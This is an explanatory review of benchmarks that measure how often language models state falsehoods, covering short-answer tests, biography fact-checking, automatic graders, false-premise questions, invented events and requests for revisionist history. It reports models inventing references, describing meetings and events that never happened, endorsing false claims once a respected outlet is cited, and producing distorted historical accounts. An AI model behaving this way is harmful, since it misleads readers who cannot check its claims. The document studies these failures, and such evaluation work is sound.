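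When the cautious model gives an answer, it is right 97% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 gives 190 more correct answers, so it would be more useful to a student who can check every answer. Its 104 additional errors could easily matter more to an editor who prints answers without checking them.

Neither measure is enough by itself. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. The rate can also stay high while errors become rare. In November 2025 GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination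 rate is less than a third lower than GPT-5's, but its share of wrong answers is three quarters lower. Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress. The best net score a year earlier was 4.8.

Memorised questions don't seem to explain these gains. Artificial Analysis has published only some of the questions. When it launched version 1.1, the 86 models it had tested scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If models had learned the published answers, they should have scored higher on the public questions.

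It is harder to say how well the models do on history. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus, the overall leader in November 2025, also led in humanities and social sciences. But for individual fields, the leaderboard colours each score by how it compares with other models' scores. This helps in choosing a model but not in estimating how often it misattributes an idea. The questions do include attributions, such as who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, about a traveller who happens to look at the only real barn among many façades. The reference answer is Carl Ginet, although another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, made the example famous. One model replied that it did not know but that it could have been Goldman or Ginet, and its answer received the mark "not attempted".

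### Examinations in history

Language models used to score low on history tests. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) turned a database on some 600 past societies into four-option questions in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the seven models tested, with 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The questions were about whole societies, such as whether one had writing, and not about individuals. Chartier, Dakkoune and colleagues (2024) asked ten models 62 questions in French, each worded in several ways, in *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage (LLM)*. Most were about battles and sieges in the west of France. GPT-4 did best, with 54%. Models that answered one wording of a question correctly sometimes got another wrong.

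Current models do much better on school examinations. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers of the Polish school-leaving examination from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while pupils averaged 44.1%. An experienced examiner checked the marks. The papers and their official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Most questions also come with texts, maps or photographs, which makes the examination partly a test of reading.

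Almost all the models did worse on Polish history than on the history of the rest of the world. The gap was negligible for the two highest-scoring models and ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points for the other six. Grok 4 scored 97.6% on global history and 91.7% on Polish history. Such a gap would be expected if models learn best what their training text repeats most, but Trzoss and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the Polish questions may simply have been harder.

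Some of the models' worst failures were on chronology. In one question, they had to pick the oldest of three quoted documents. They recognised the documents, but only Grok 4 and the two Gemini models picked the right one every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overall leader, scored zero on it in three attempts. On other questions, models named the right people but placed them in the wrong period, especially in the decades of communist rule.

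Scores are far lower on questions that professional historians wrote for their own field. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the Chinese imperial examination, which selected officials for about 1,300 years. The historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 marking criteria. On the three tasks that involve explaining terms, setting out facts and reasoning from evidence, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored highest, with 28 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 14 in its reasoning mode.

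The grader checks whether an answer makes each point on the historians' list, so a short, accurate answer scores badly, and a score of 28 does not mean that 72% of the answer was false. The marking scheme also penalizes faults such as invented facts, but no type of penalty applied to the four best models in more than 5% of cases. Omissions therefore seem to explain more of the low scores than errors do. A prompt that asked for professional work raised Kimi K2 Thinking's score from 23 to 36, so scores under the standard prompt can understate a model's knowledge.

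The models were weakest at bringing together conflicting views. Most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for this skill, and the best met about 23%. These percentages are rough because only 97 of the 10,891 criteria test the skill. The weakness is still relevant to disputed inventions.

Essay marks on both examinations are a poor measure of factual reliability, because a model can evidently produce the form of a historical argument much more easily than its content. The best model scored 87 on the Chinese test's fourth task, an examination essay in a prescribed classical form. On the Polish examination, some essay topics required candidates to argue against a given thesis. Models that argued for it by mistake averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, and those that argued against it averaged 14.69.

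*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) reviews five history benchmarks. Scores were lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, and lower on global history than on Western history. The Polish results fit the regional pattern but not the one for question format, since most of their questions are open and the scores are still close to the maximum. The amount of detail graders require seems to matter at least as much as whether a question is open.

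### Historical questions in Arabic

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) comes closest to measuring confident falsehoods about the past. Its test has 827 questions in Arabic, of which 29% (about 240) depend on people, events or facts from before 1999. People judged the answers of 17 models and counted confident errors, but not hedged ones, as hallucinations. On the historical questions, hallucination rates ranged from 29% for GPT-5 to 90% for Noon, a small Arabic model. Claude Opus 4 had the second-lowest rate, at 37.5%.

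These figures are shares of all the historical questions, so they are not comparable with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates, which exclude correct answers from the total. They are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to make models hallucinate. Alansari and Luqman first tested the 17 models on 1,153 questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more to exploit the same weaknesses. Some have a false premise, such as a question asking what year two singers performed together when they never did.

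The scores seem to reflect more than knowledge. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 83% of the historical questions and the smaller o4-mini on 53%, although o3 had answered more than twice as many questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified. The instruction to answer briefly may have contributed, since o3 gave the shortest answers, about five words on average, and an answer that is only a name leaves no room to express doubt.

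### Disputed answers and inventions

Test designers need questions with one right answer, so they remove disputed ones. Haas and colleagues dropped questions whose sources disagreed, and Alansari and Luqman left out those on which reliable sources conflict. Checkers for FACTS Parametric had to rate an answer as inaccurate if they found evidence online both for and against it. Gao and colleagues also discarded highly contested questions, although their reference answers list the competing views on some unsettled points. These exclusions make the marking fair, but they also mean that a high score is evidence of how well a model handles facts such as birth dates and offices held, and hardly any evidence of how well it handles disputes such as who deserves credit for the telephone.

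Few of the questions concern inventions. HalluScore sorts its questions into 13 fields, including economics and sport, but has no field for inventions. Its occasional questions about them, such as who had the idea of catheterisation (inserting a thin tube into the body), are too few to yield a separate score. The older true-or-false statements made from Wikipedia's list of inventors are too easy to serve as a substitute.

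If SimpleQA Verified did include the question "Who invented the telephone?", with "Alexander Graham Bell" as the reference answer, the replies "Bell" and "Bell, although Meucci and Gray have rival claims" would both be marked correct, with no extra credit for mentioning the rival claims. A reply that explained what Bourseul, Reis, Meucci, Gray and Bell had each done, and concluded that the answer depends on what "invented" means, would be marked as not attempted, the same as "I don't know".

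## Biographies checked one fact at a time

When someone asks a chatbot for a biography, the model chooses which facts to include, whereas in a short-answer test the researcher chooses what to ask. A 150-word biography can contain more than thirty claims, some right and some wrong, so rating the whole text "true" or "false" is not very informative. Researchers therefore split such texts into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check them separately.

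### How FActScore works

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure that most later work follows. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread over four regions of the world and five levels of prominence. A person's level depended on either mentions in training text or views of their Wikipedia page, whichever count was larger. The researchers sent each model the words "Tell me a bio of" and a name, and set aside replies in which the model declined to answer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, and people corrected the result. Experienced fact-checkers then compared every fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant", at a cost of about $4 per biography.

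For a biography *y*, the score is:

- *f*(*y*) = supported facts in *y* / all facts in *y*

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the biographies it wrote.

Suppose a model writes: "Alexander Graham Bell was born in Edinburgh in 1847. He taught deaf students in Boston and received a U.S. patent for the telephone in 1878. He also invented the phonograph, which recorded sound on tinfoil." The patent dates from 1876, and Thomas Edison invented the phonograph.

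| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Bell was born in Edinburgh | Supported |
| Bell was born in 1847 | Supported |
| Bell taught deaf students | Supported |
| Bell taught in Boston | Supported |
| Bell received a U.S. patent for the telephone | Supported |
| He received it in 1878 | Not supported |
| Bell invented the phonograph | Not supported |
| The phonograph recorded sound on tinfoil | Irrelevant |

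Five of the eight facts have support, so *f*(*y*) = 5/8, or 62.5%. If the checkers accepted only sentences without errors, the score would be one in three. The last fact is true, but it describes an invention that Bell did not make, so it is irrelevant to his biography. Min and colleagues' published percentages imply that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so wrongly crediting him with the invention lowers the score as much as two errors would.

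The score is an average over biographies, so a long biography counts no more than a short one. If the model had written only one other biography, with two facts, both supported, its FActScore would be about 81%, although only seven of the ten facts overall were supported. Facts in the same biography also tend to be right or wrong together, so *It's All Training* (2026), which applies the procedure to 500 subjects from Wikipedia, bases its margins of error on the number of subjects instead of the much larger number of facts.

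### Scores since 2023

In 2023 InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity's chatbot, which searched the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 facts on average, of which roughly 14 failed the check. Its score was 80% for the most prominent people and 16% for the least prominent, and Perplexity's also fell, by half. Errors became more common towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with details many sources repeat, such as nationality and profession, and because an early error leads to later ones. A test made of separate short questions can't detect whether one error leads to another.

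Newer models rarely make errors on well-documented subjects. LongFact, a test that Wei and others introduced in 2024, has 2,280 prompts that call for long answers, across 38 topics. Fan, Delsad and colleagues report in *HALLUHARD* (2026) that the GPT-5 models brought the error rate on LongFact down to about 1% without search. Models still make plenty of errors in tests on more obscure subjects, but the three tests described next used models almost entirely from 2025 or earlier, and short-answer scores have risen a good deal since then.

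*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The subjects include businesses and paintings as well as people. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that must include three details, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. A program first compares the answer with Wikipedia's description to check whether it concerns the right subject, then looks for the three details. An answer can earn three points, and an abstention earns one.

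GPT-5 scored highest, with 65.6% of the points after an adjustment for difficulty. It declined 10% of the questions, and 8% of its answers failed the first check. In the remaining answers, about 24% of the details were wrong or missing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, declined 31% of the questions and failed the first check in 44% of its answers. In the rest, it got 52% of the details wrong or left them out. Larger models usually identify the subject correctly but make mistakes on particulars. About 40% of the answers from the commercial models had exactly one detail wrong or missing. Robertson and colleagues count missing details as hallucinations too, but leaving out someone's birthplace is not a falsehood, so 24% is better treated as an upper limit on GPT-5's false details.

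In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked each reply himself, needing no reference work because the facts were about his own life. The abstract gives the number of models as 29, but the ranking lists 33. Thirteen of the ranked models made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors, Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made at least ten.

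Many of the errors were close enough to the truth that a reader who didn't know him would have no reason to doubt them. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and placed it in Lille or Bordeaux instead of Rennes. One credited him with a program called AstOrGen, when he had written one called Astor, and another credited him with software by his former students.

Monperrus checked one answer per model about one person, so finding zero errors is weak evidence that a model seldom errs on people like him. The error counts also aren't adjusted for length. GPT-5 nano made no errors but gave the shortest answer, and gpt-oss-20b gave the longest, about eight times as long. Monperrus considers himself representative of average individuals, but a researcher with a long record of publications surely appears more often in training text than most people do.

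Conversations add another source of error, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a language model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite sources for their claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60% from memory and 30% with web search. These rates include true claims that the cited source does not support.

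The rates rose during conversations in the three fields other than programming, and later answers repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers. Errors in a biography can carry over in the same way. If a model wrongly credits Bell with the phonograph and the user asks how he came to think of it, the model starts its next answer from that mistake.

The questions on research papers show the same pattern as KGHaluBench. Without search, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 gave a faulty reference for 28% of its claims, but the cited work did not support the content of 74%. In a separate set of short questions, models gave false answers about little-known artworks and papers more often than about ones Fan and colleagues had made up. The researchers suspect that real but obscure things appear in training text just enough to make a guess likely.

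### Short answers, long answers and the recall term

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported, so a model can raise its score by writing less. The biography of Bell would score 100% if it stopped after its first sentence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to make fewer errors. The trained version with the highest precision, 37.4% against 35.1% for the original model, averaged 0.6 claims per biography. It gave 0.4 supported facts per biography, compared with twelve from the original.

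One remedy is to publish the number of facts alongside the score, as Min and colleagues recommend and *Factuality on Demand* (2026) does. LongFact goes further and builds length into the score. If an answer has *T* facts, *S* of them supported, and a good answer should have *K* supported facts, then:

- precision *P* = *S* / *T*
- recall *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*
- F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

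Amatya and colleagues set *K* at 20 for biographies. The table applies that value to three versions of Bell's life.

| Biography | Supported / all facts | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 2 / 2 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Whole example | 5 / 8 | 62.5% | 25% | 36% |
| Long version, half of it unsupported | 20 / 40 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The recall term removes the advantage of saying little, but it introduces a bias towards length. The long version scores much higher than the first sentence, although it contains twenty unsupported facts and the first sentence contains none. For a reader who can't check the details, the first sentence should rank higher.

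Scores also depend on *K*. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, because its answers were shorter. Researchers often set *K* to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different group changed F1@*K* by more than ten points for identical answers.

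Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call this way of setting the target brittle because what a good answer needs depends on the question, not on how much other models write. They build a list of reference facts from retrieved documents and measure how many the answer covers. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and importance to the subject, and they use the ratings as weights.

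The weights address another weakness of FActScore, its equal treatment of all facts. In the example, misdating Bell's patent by two years lowers the score as much as placing his birth in the wrong country would. Even serious omissions don't lower the score. Min and colleagues give the case of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after losing her place in it. Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the most important facts better than the full list, though coverage of the full list was poor. The best model on biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, included 10.9% of the reference facts.

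### True facts that fail, and false stories that pass

A fact counts as unsupported if the reference, Wikipedia, doesn't mention it, even if it is true. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the web for them. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. By that count, gaps in Wikipedia explain only a small part of ChatGPT's low scores.

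Amatya and colleagues found a much larger effect with automatic checking. When they checked claims against passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points, and the ranking of the models changed. The passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web pages had supported. The difference from the earlier figure probably has several causes. A program can overlook a passage a person would find, and web pages can repeat a false claim.

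Comparing scores across studies is therefore risky. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 35.1% on biographies in the study by Amatya and colleagues, who searched the web for each claim. The same model had a precision of 8.0% in the study by Jafari and colleagues, who checked all claims against one set of documents retrieved for the question. The studies also covered different people and used different prompts. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the share of the model's statements that are true.

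Errors can also pass the check. "After his famous call to Watson, Bell obtained the telephone patent" splits into two true facts, that Bell called Watson and that he obtained the patent. But the order is wrong, because the patent came first. The check misses this error unless whoever splits the sentence lists the order as a separate fact. A biography can therefore get cause and effect badly wrong and still score 100%.

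Namesakes cause similar errors. Bell's father, Alexander Melville Bell, devised Visible Speech, a set of written symbols for the sounds of language. If a model attributes it to "Alexander Bell", a checker that searches the web will find pages that seem to support the claim. Perplexity's chatbot made a cruder mistake in 2023, when it was asked about the life of John Estes and gave facts about the actor William Estes. Min and colleagues prevent some of these errors by limiting their automatic checker to the subject's own Wikipedia page. Robertson and colleagues add the person's lifespan to the name in questions about people.

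Min and colleagues chose biographies because they expected few debatable facts, but credit for inventions was debatable even in biographies. Two fact-checkers disagreed over the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". Fischer patented a metal detector in 1931 and is labeled an inventor in the title of his Wikipedia page, but Alexander Graham Bell had made one in 1881.

### How well automatic graders do

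Checking by hand is slow and expensive, so nearly all recent scores, including SimpleQA's, come from automatic graders. Several studies have compared these graders with human checkers. LongFact's grader, SAFE, searches the web for each claim but reads only the short extracts on the results page. Fan and colleagues built a grader that opens the full documents. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, which compares each claim with ten search results.

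| Grader | What it decides | Agreement with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Whether a source supports a claim | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' grader | Whether a source supports a claim | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| VeriScore | Whether web results support a claim | 84% | 78% |
| KGHaluBench's second check | Whether an answer contains a given detail | 87.7% | Not reported |

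The first two rows are based on little more than 120 claims, so the six-point gap between them is uncertain. KGHaluBench's first check, which tests whether a response is about the right subject, matched human judgments only about 78% of the time at the setting Robertson and colleagues preferred.

VeriScore is wrong more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one, a difference that the overall agreement rate doesn't show. Where both human checkers agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Suppose it accepts 35 of 100 claims. At those rates, about 34 of the accepted claims and 23 of the rejected ones have support, so the true share is about 57%, but the published score would be 35%. The audit covered only 300 claims, but a bias of this size would matter more than most differences between models.

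A grader can also be accurate on average but unreliable on particular facts. The best automatic version of FActScore gave ChatGPT a score of 58.7%, close to the 58.3% from human graders, but its F1 for spotting unsupported facts was only about 70 out of 100. The supported facts it wrongly flagged nearly balanced the unsupported ones it missed. That is good enough for ranking models but little help to an editor who wants to know whether one date is right.

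Graders do much worse without documents. When ChatGPT judged the facts in biographies it had written from memory alone, it put their accuracy at 90.1%, over thirty points too high. Later models have the same difficulty. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol whether whole answers by older models contradicted known facts, without giving it a source to check against. It missed 17% of the answers that contained such an error and wrongly flagged 48% of those with no factual error. On another collection, in which each faulty answer contained a single planted error, it missed 28% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 12% of the others.

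GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence did little to reveal its mistakes. Across five types of error, it was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones. Liu and colleagues also tested cheaper models that return only a verdict and a probability. The best of these, from Perplexity, flagged 96% of the answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one, even with the source text supplied. GPT-6 Sol flagged 91% of the answers with one error. A cheaper model is therefore more likely to pass a biography with one wrong date than one with several errors.

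Monperrus made the grader's task far easier by giving it a list of the false statements he had already found across all the biographies. The grader only had to identify which ones appeared in a given text. The F1 scores were 0.29 for GPT-4o mini, 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro, which still missed one in eight of the listed errors. A grader that works from such a list also can't catch new falsehoods, so someone who knows the subject's life still has to read each new model's biography.

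## Questions that contain a falsehood

A request for a biography of Bell assumes only that Bell existed, but some questions assume something untrue, which is called a false premise. For example, "What did James Watt and Friedrich Nietzsche discuss when they met?" assumes that the two men met. Watt, the Scottish engineer who improved the steam engine, died in 1819, and Nietzsche, the German philosopher, was born in 1844. No answer about their conversation can be right, so a good reply has to reject the premise.

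Being able to recall the relevant facts isn't enough for a model to catch a false premise. When asked about a conversation between two famous men whose lives didn't overlap, a model may describe the meeting even if it gives both men's dates correctly when asked for them, because the question isn't about dates. Any internal signal that the names are familiar would also make the model more likely to answer.

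People ask such questions without intending to mislead. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. The models tested answered these questions as fluently as sound ones, so readers could not detect a false premise from the style of an answer. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored sound questions 0.93 on average and questions with a false premise 0.84.

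### Meetings that could not have happened

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would describe meetings that could not have happened. They listed 400 notable people, picked 1,500 pairs whose lifetimes did not overlap, and gave models the prompt "tell me about the famous meeting" between the two. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, classified each reply as confirming or denying the meeting. A reply counted as a hallucination if it confirmed the meeting or failed to decline.

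In a second task, the models were asked for academic references supporting 1,780 false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. The right response was again to refuse. If a model supplied references, a program looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The table shows seven of the 14 models, all from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Went along with the meeting | Gave references for the false claim | References that could not be found |
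|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 48% | 33% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0% | 73% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 67% | 62% |
| Llama-2 13B | 27% | 80% | 75% |
| OLMo 7B | 66% | 95% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 76% | 78% |
| Alpaca 7B | 87% | 3% | 72% |

These scores are out of date, but they show how widely models can differ. Some rejected practically every invented meeting and others accepted most of them. Size does not explain the difference, since the 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2 both scored 0% while the 13B version scored 27%. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that the better models refuse because of their post-training. The judge agreed with people on only 83 of 100 replies. Four models could not have scored 0% if it had often mistaken denials for confirmations, so it probably missed some confirmations, and the true rates may be higher.

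The models do not seem to have got these meetings from their training text. For three models that often accepted the false premise, Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for documents that mentioned both people and rarely found any. Of the three, only OLMo had public training data, so the result is more certain for OLMo than for the two Llama models.

GPT-4 rejected the false meetings but supplied references for about half of the false claims, which suggests that false premises pose more than one kind of difficulty. The prompt for references probably contributed to this difference, because it instructed models to list each reference "without additional information", which left no room for a correction. Alpaca had the best result on references and the worst on meetings, so a model's score on one kind of false premise is a poor guide to its score on another. The test did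 not check whether the references that exist support the claims.

### Events that never took place

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked about things that, unlike Watt and Nietzsche, never existed. Their 62,411 invented names include medical terms and 1,168 historical events. To name an event, a program joined a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word from another event's name, such as "Wagner". It then discarded every name that occurred in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search later flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, but leaving those names out did not change the findings. Some of the names are clumsy, such as "Hama Battle of Fort". Human raters found the invented events, works and places as plausible as rare real ones but less specific.

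Each model had to say whether a named event, work or place existed, what the name referred to, when it happened or began, and where. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions on which the model gave information instead of abstaining, since any information about something invented is false. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers automatically. These are the rates for a sample of about a thousand invented events, works and places.

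| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

When asked directly whether invented things existed, GPT-OSS 20B almost never said that they did, but when asked where they were, it gave a location for two thirds of them. Lack of knowledge cannot explain that gap, because the model had the information it needed to abstain. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster" and placed it in New York.

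Newer and larger models were not always better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions, and the largest Qwen 3 model did worse than the second largest. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest rates in most columns partly because it abstained fairly often even on common things that do exist.

Jung and Gonen then compared the invented names with real ones, some rare (at most 15 occurrences in Dolma) and some common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the abstention rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare names but only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. A model that readily describes an invented battle will therefore tend to answer readily about a real skirmish that only a dozen documents mention. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, and some answers about the skirmish may be right. But Fan and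 colleagues found more false answers about little-known works than about invented ones, so a model that passes a test of invented names could still do badly on obscure history.

A reply that rejects a false premise can still contain other false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false information in 11 of them. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that the Delta Air train crash had happened, but then described a plausible but false incident in which a derailment near Atlanta's airport grounded a plane.

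### The strength of the premise

"Why did Meucci's telephone patent fail to make him rich?" assumes the patent more strongly than "Did Meucci patent the telephone?" *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied the strength of such assumptions over five levels. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B correctly handled 72.7% of false claims at the weakest level and 15.5% at the strongest. Medium reasoning raised these rates to 78.8% and 29.6%. Reasoning helped Qwen 3 8B more, raising its accuracy at the strongest level from 36.5% to 55.2%.

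In both studies, more reasoning helped when the model stayed the same. Jung and Gonen found that GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less when they gave it more room to reason. The reasoning models they tested hallucinated more than ordinary ones, which seems to contradict this, but that comparison was between different models.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the effect of strong premises. In its experiment, models often noticed when a problem lacked information they needed, but they seldom questioned an unsupported statement that supplied it. They did not adopt equally unsupported statements that were useless for the answer. By this account, a model asked when Meucci's patent expired may notice that the patent's date is missing. But if the question adds that the patent ran for 17 years from 1871, the model has all it needs and calculates 1888. The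 experiment used premises that nothing contradicted, so it is only indirect evidence about premises that conflict with what a model has learned.

The strongest models still accept some false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0% for honesty about false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *is claude mythos the most dishonest or does the system card* points out that the original plot's caption reads "Dishonesty rate", which would reverse the meaning. The caption is probably wrong, because *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 pushes back on false premises 77.2% of the time and that, among recent Anthropic models, only Mythos does better. If the caption is wrong, the best of these models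 in April 2026 still failed to correct about one false premise in five, on a test that Anthropic presumably made difficult.

Developers could train models to challenge more premises, but the models may then reject true ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested methods for catching false premises on four benchmarks. The methods that caught more of them consistently did worse on questions with true premises, and overall accuracy fell when the mix of questions was realistic. This happened because the fact-checking step often rejected premises simply because it could not verify them. On historical questions, that would mean denying real events because few people wrote about them.

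### False claims with a respectable source

A false premise may be more persuasive if it comes with a source. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, collected about 82,000 false claims about science, popular culture, politics and history. They gave a model each claim on its own, then with an invented attribution such as "As reported in The Wall Street Journal". In one version they chose the outlet at random, and in the other they chose one that suited the subject.

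The test used three fairly small models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o mini elaborated or endorsed 24% of the claims when they had no source, 64% with a random source and 61% with a suitable one. The rates were 35%, 53% and 46% for Mistral 7B, and 62%, 78% and 71% for Falcon 7B. GPT-4o mini was the most reliable model without a source, but it changed the most when one was added.

When a prompt said, without citing a source, that a Canadian filmmaker had created Darth Vader, GPT-4o mini answered that George Lucas was American. When the prompt attributed the claim to "analysts from Associated Press", the model wrote of "Canadian filmmaker George Lucas" and added that the analysts' research highlighted Lucas's role, although it evidently had the right information. Falcon accepted the claim that Barack Obama had won Miss Teen USA in 1997 even without a source. When the claim cited *MIT Technology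 Review*, Falcon added that the magazine's results confirmed it.

The exact rates are uncertain because the grader, GPT-4.1, was only 75.2% accurate on another hallucination test and could not look up whether an outlet had published anything. Errors of this size could account for much of GPT-4o mini's 24%, but they would not produce a rise of about 40 points unless the grader treated replies with a source very differently. The prompts were also statements, not questions. A model given "According to Reuters," and a claim may treat it as a passage to continue, so Mao and colleagues may have measured a tendency to continue the text as well as misplaced trust in Reuters.

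### Requests for a distorted version of events

The same problem of interpretation affects the largest test on contested history. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) assembled HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 events from the 20th and 21st centuries across 45 countries and regions. Each entry has a factual account and a revisionist one, a documented distortion that a government or movement has promoted. Disputed credit for an invention is different, because several claimants may have a legitimate case.

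An AI model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a speech, which made 5,500 prompts in total. Five medium-sized models answered them, and three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account or the revisionist one. Ortu and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that explicitly asked for the revisionist version, for example a social media post defending a country against "false accusations".

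| Model | Non-factual, neutral prompt | Non-factual, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

"Non-factual" is a broad label, and in a second round the graders sorted these answers by how far they had strayed from the facts. Under neutral prompts, the share of non-factual answers that endorsed the revisionist account outright ranged from 0.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 4.2% for Mistral 7B. That is roughly one in 1,000 of all answers from GPT-4.1 mini and one in 75 from Mistral 7B. Most of the other non-factual answers left out or softened the worst facts, or treated both accounts as equally valid. A softened answer might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Up to a quarter of a model's non-factual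 answers acknowledged the main facts and had only minor faults.

In some wrong answers, the model made up a story that no government had promoted. One prompt asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. It referred to the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals, but did not name it. The model described a dam that had burst on 24 August and killed hundreds of people. The vague prompt made it easier for the model to invent this. Short or ceremonial formats, such as social media posts and museum labels, had the most non-factual answers, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among those with the fewest.

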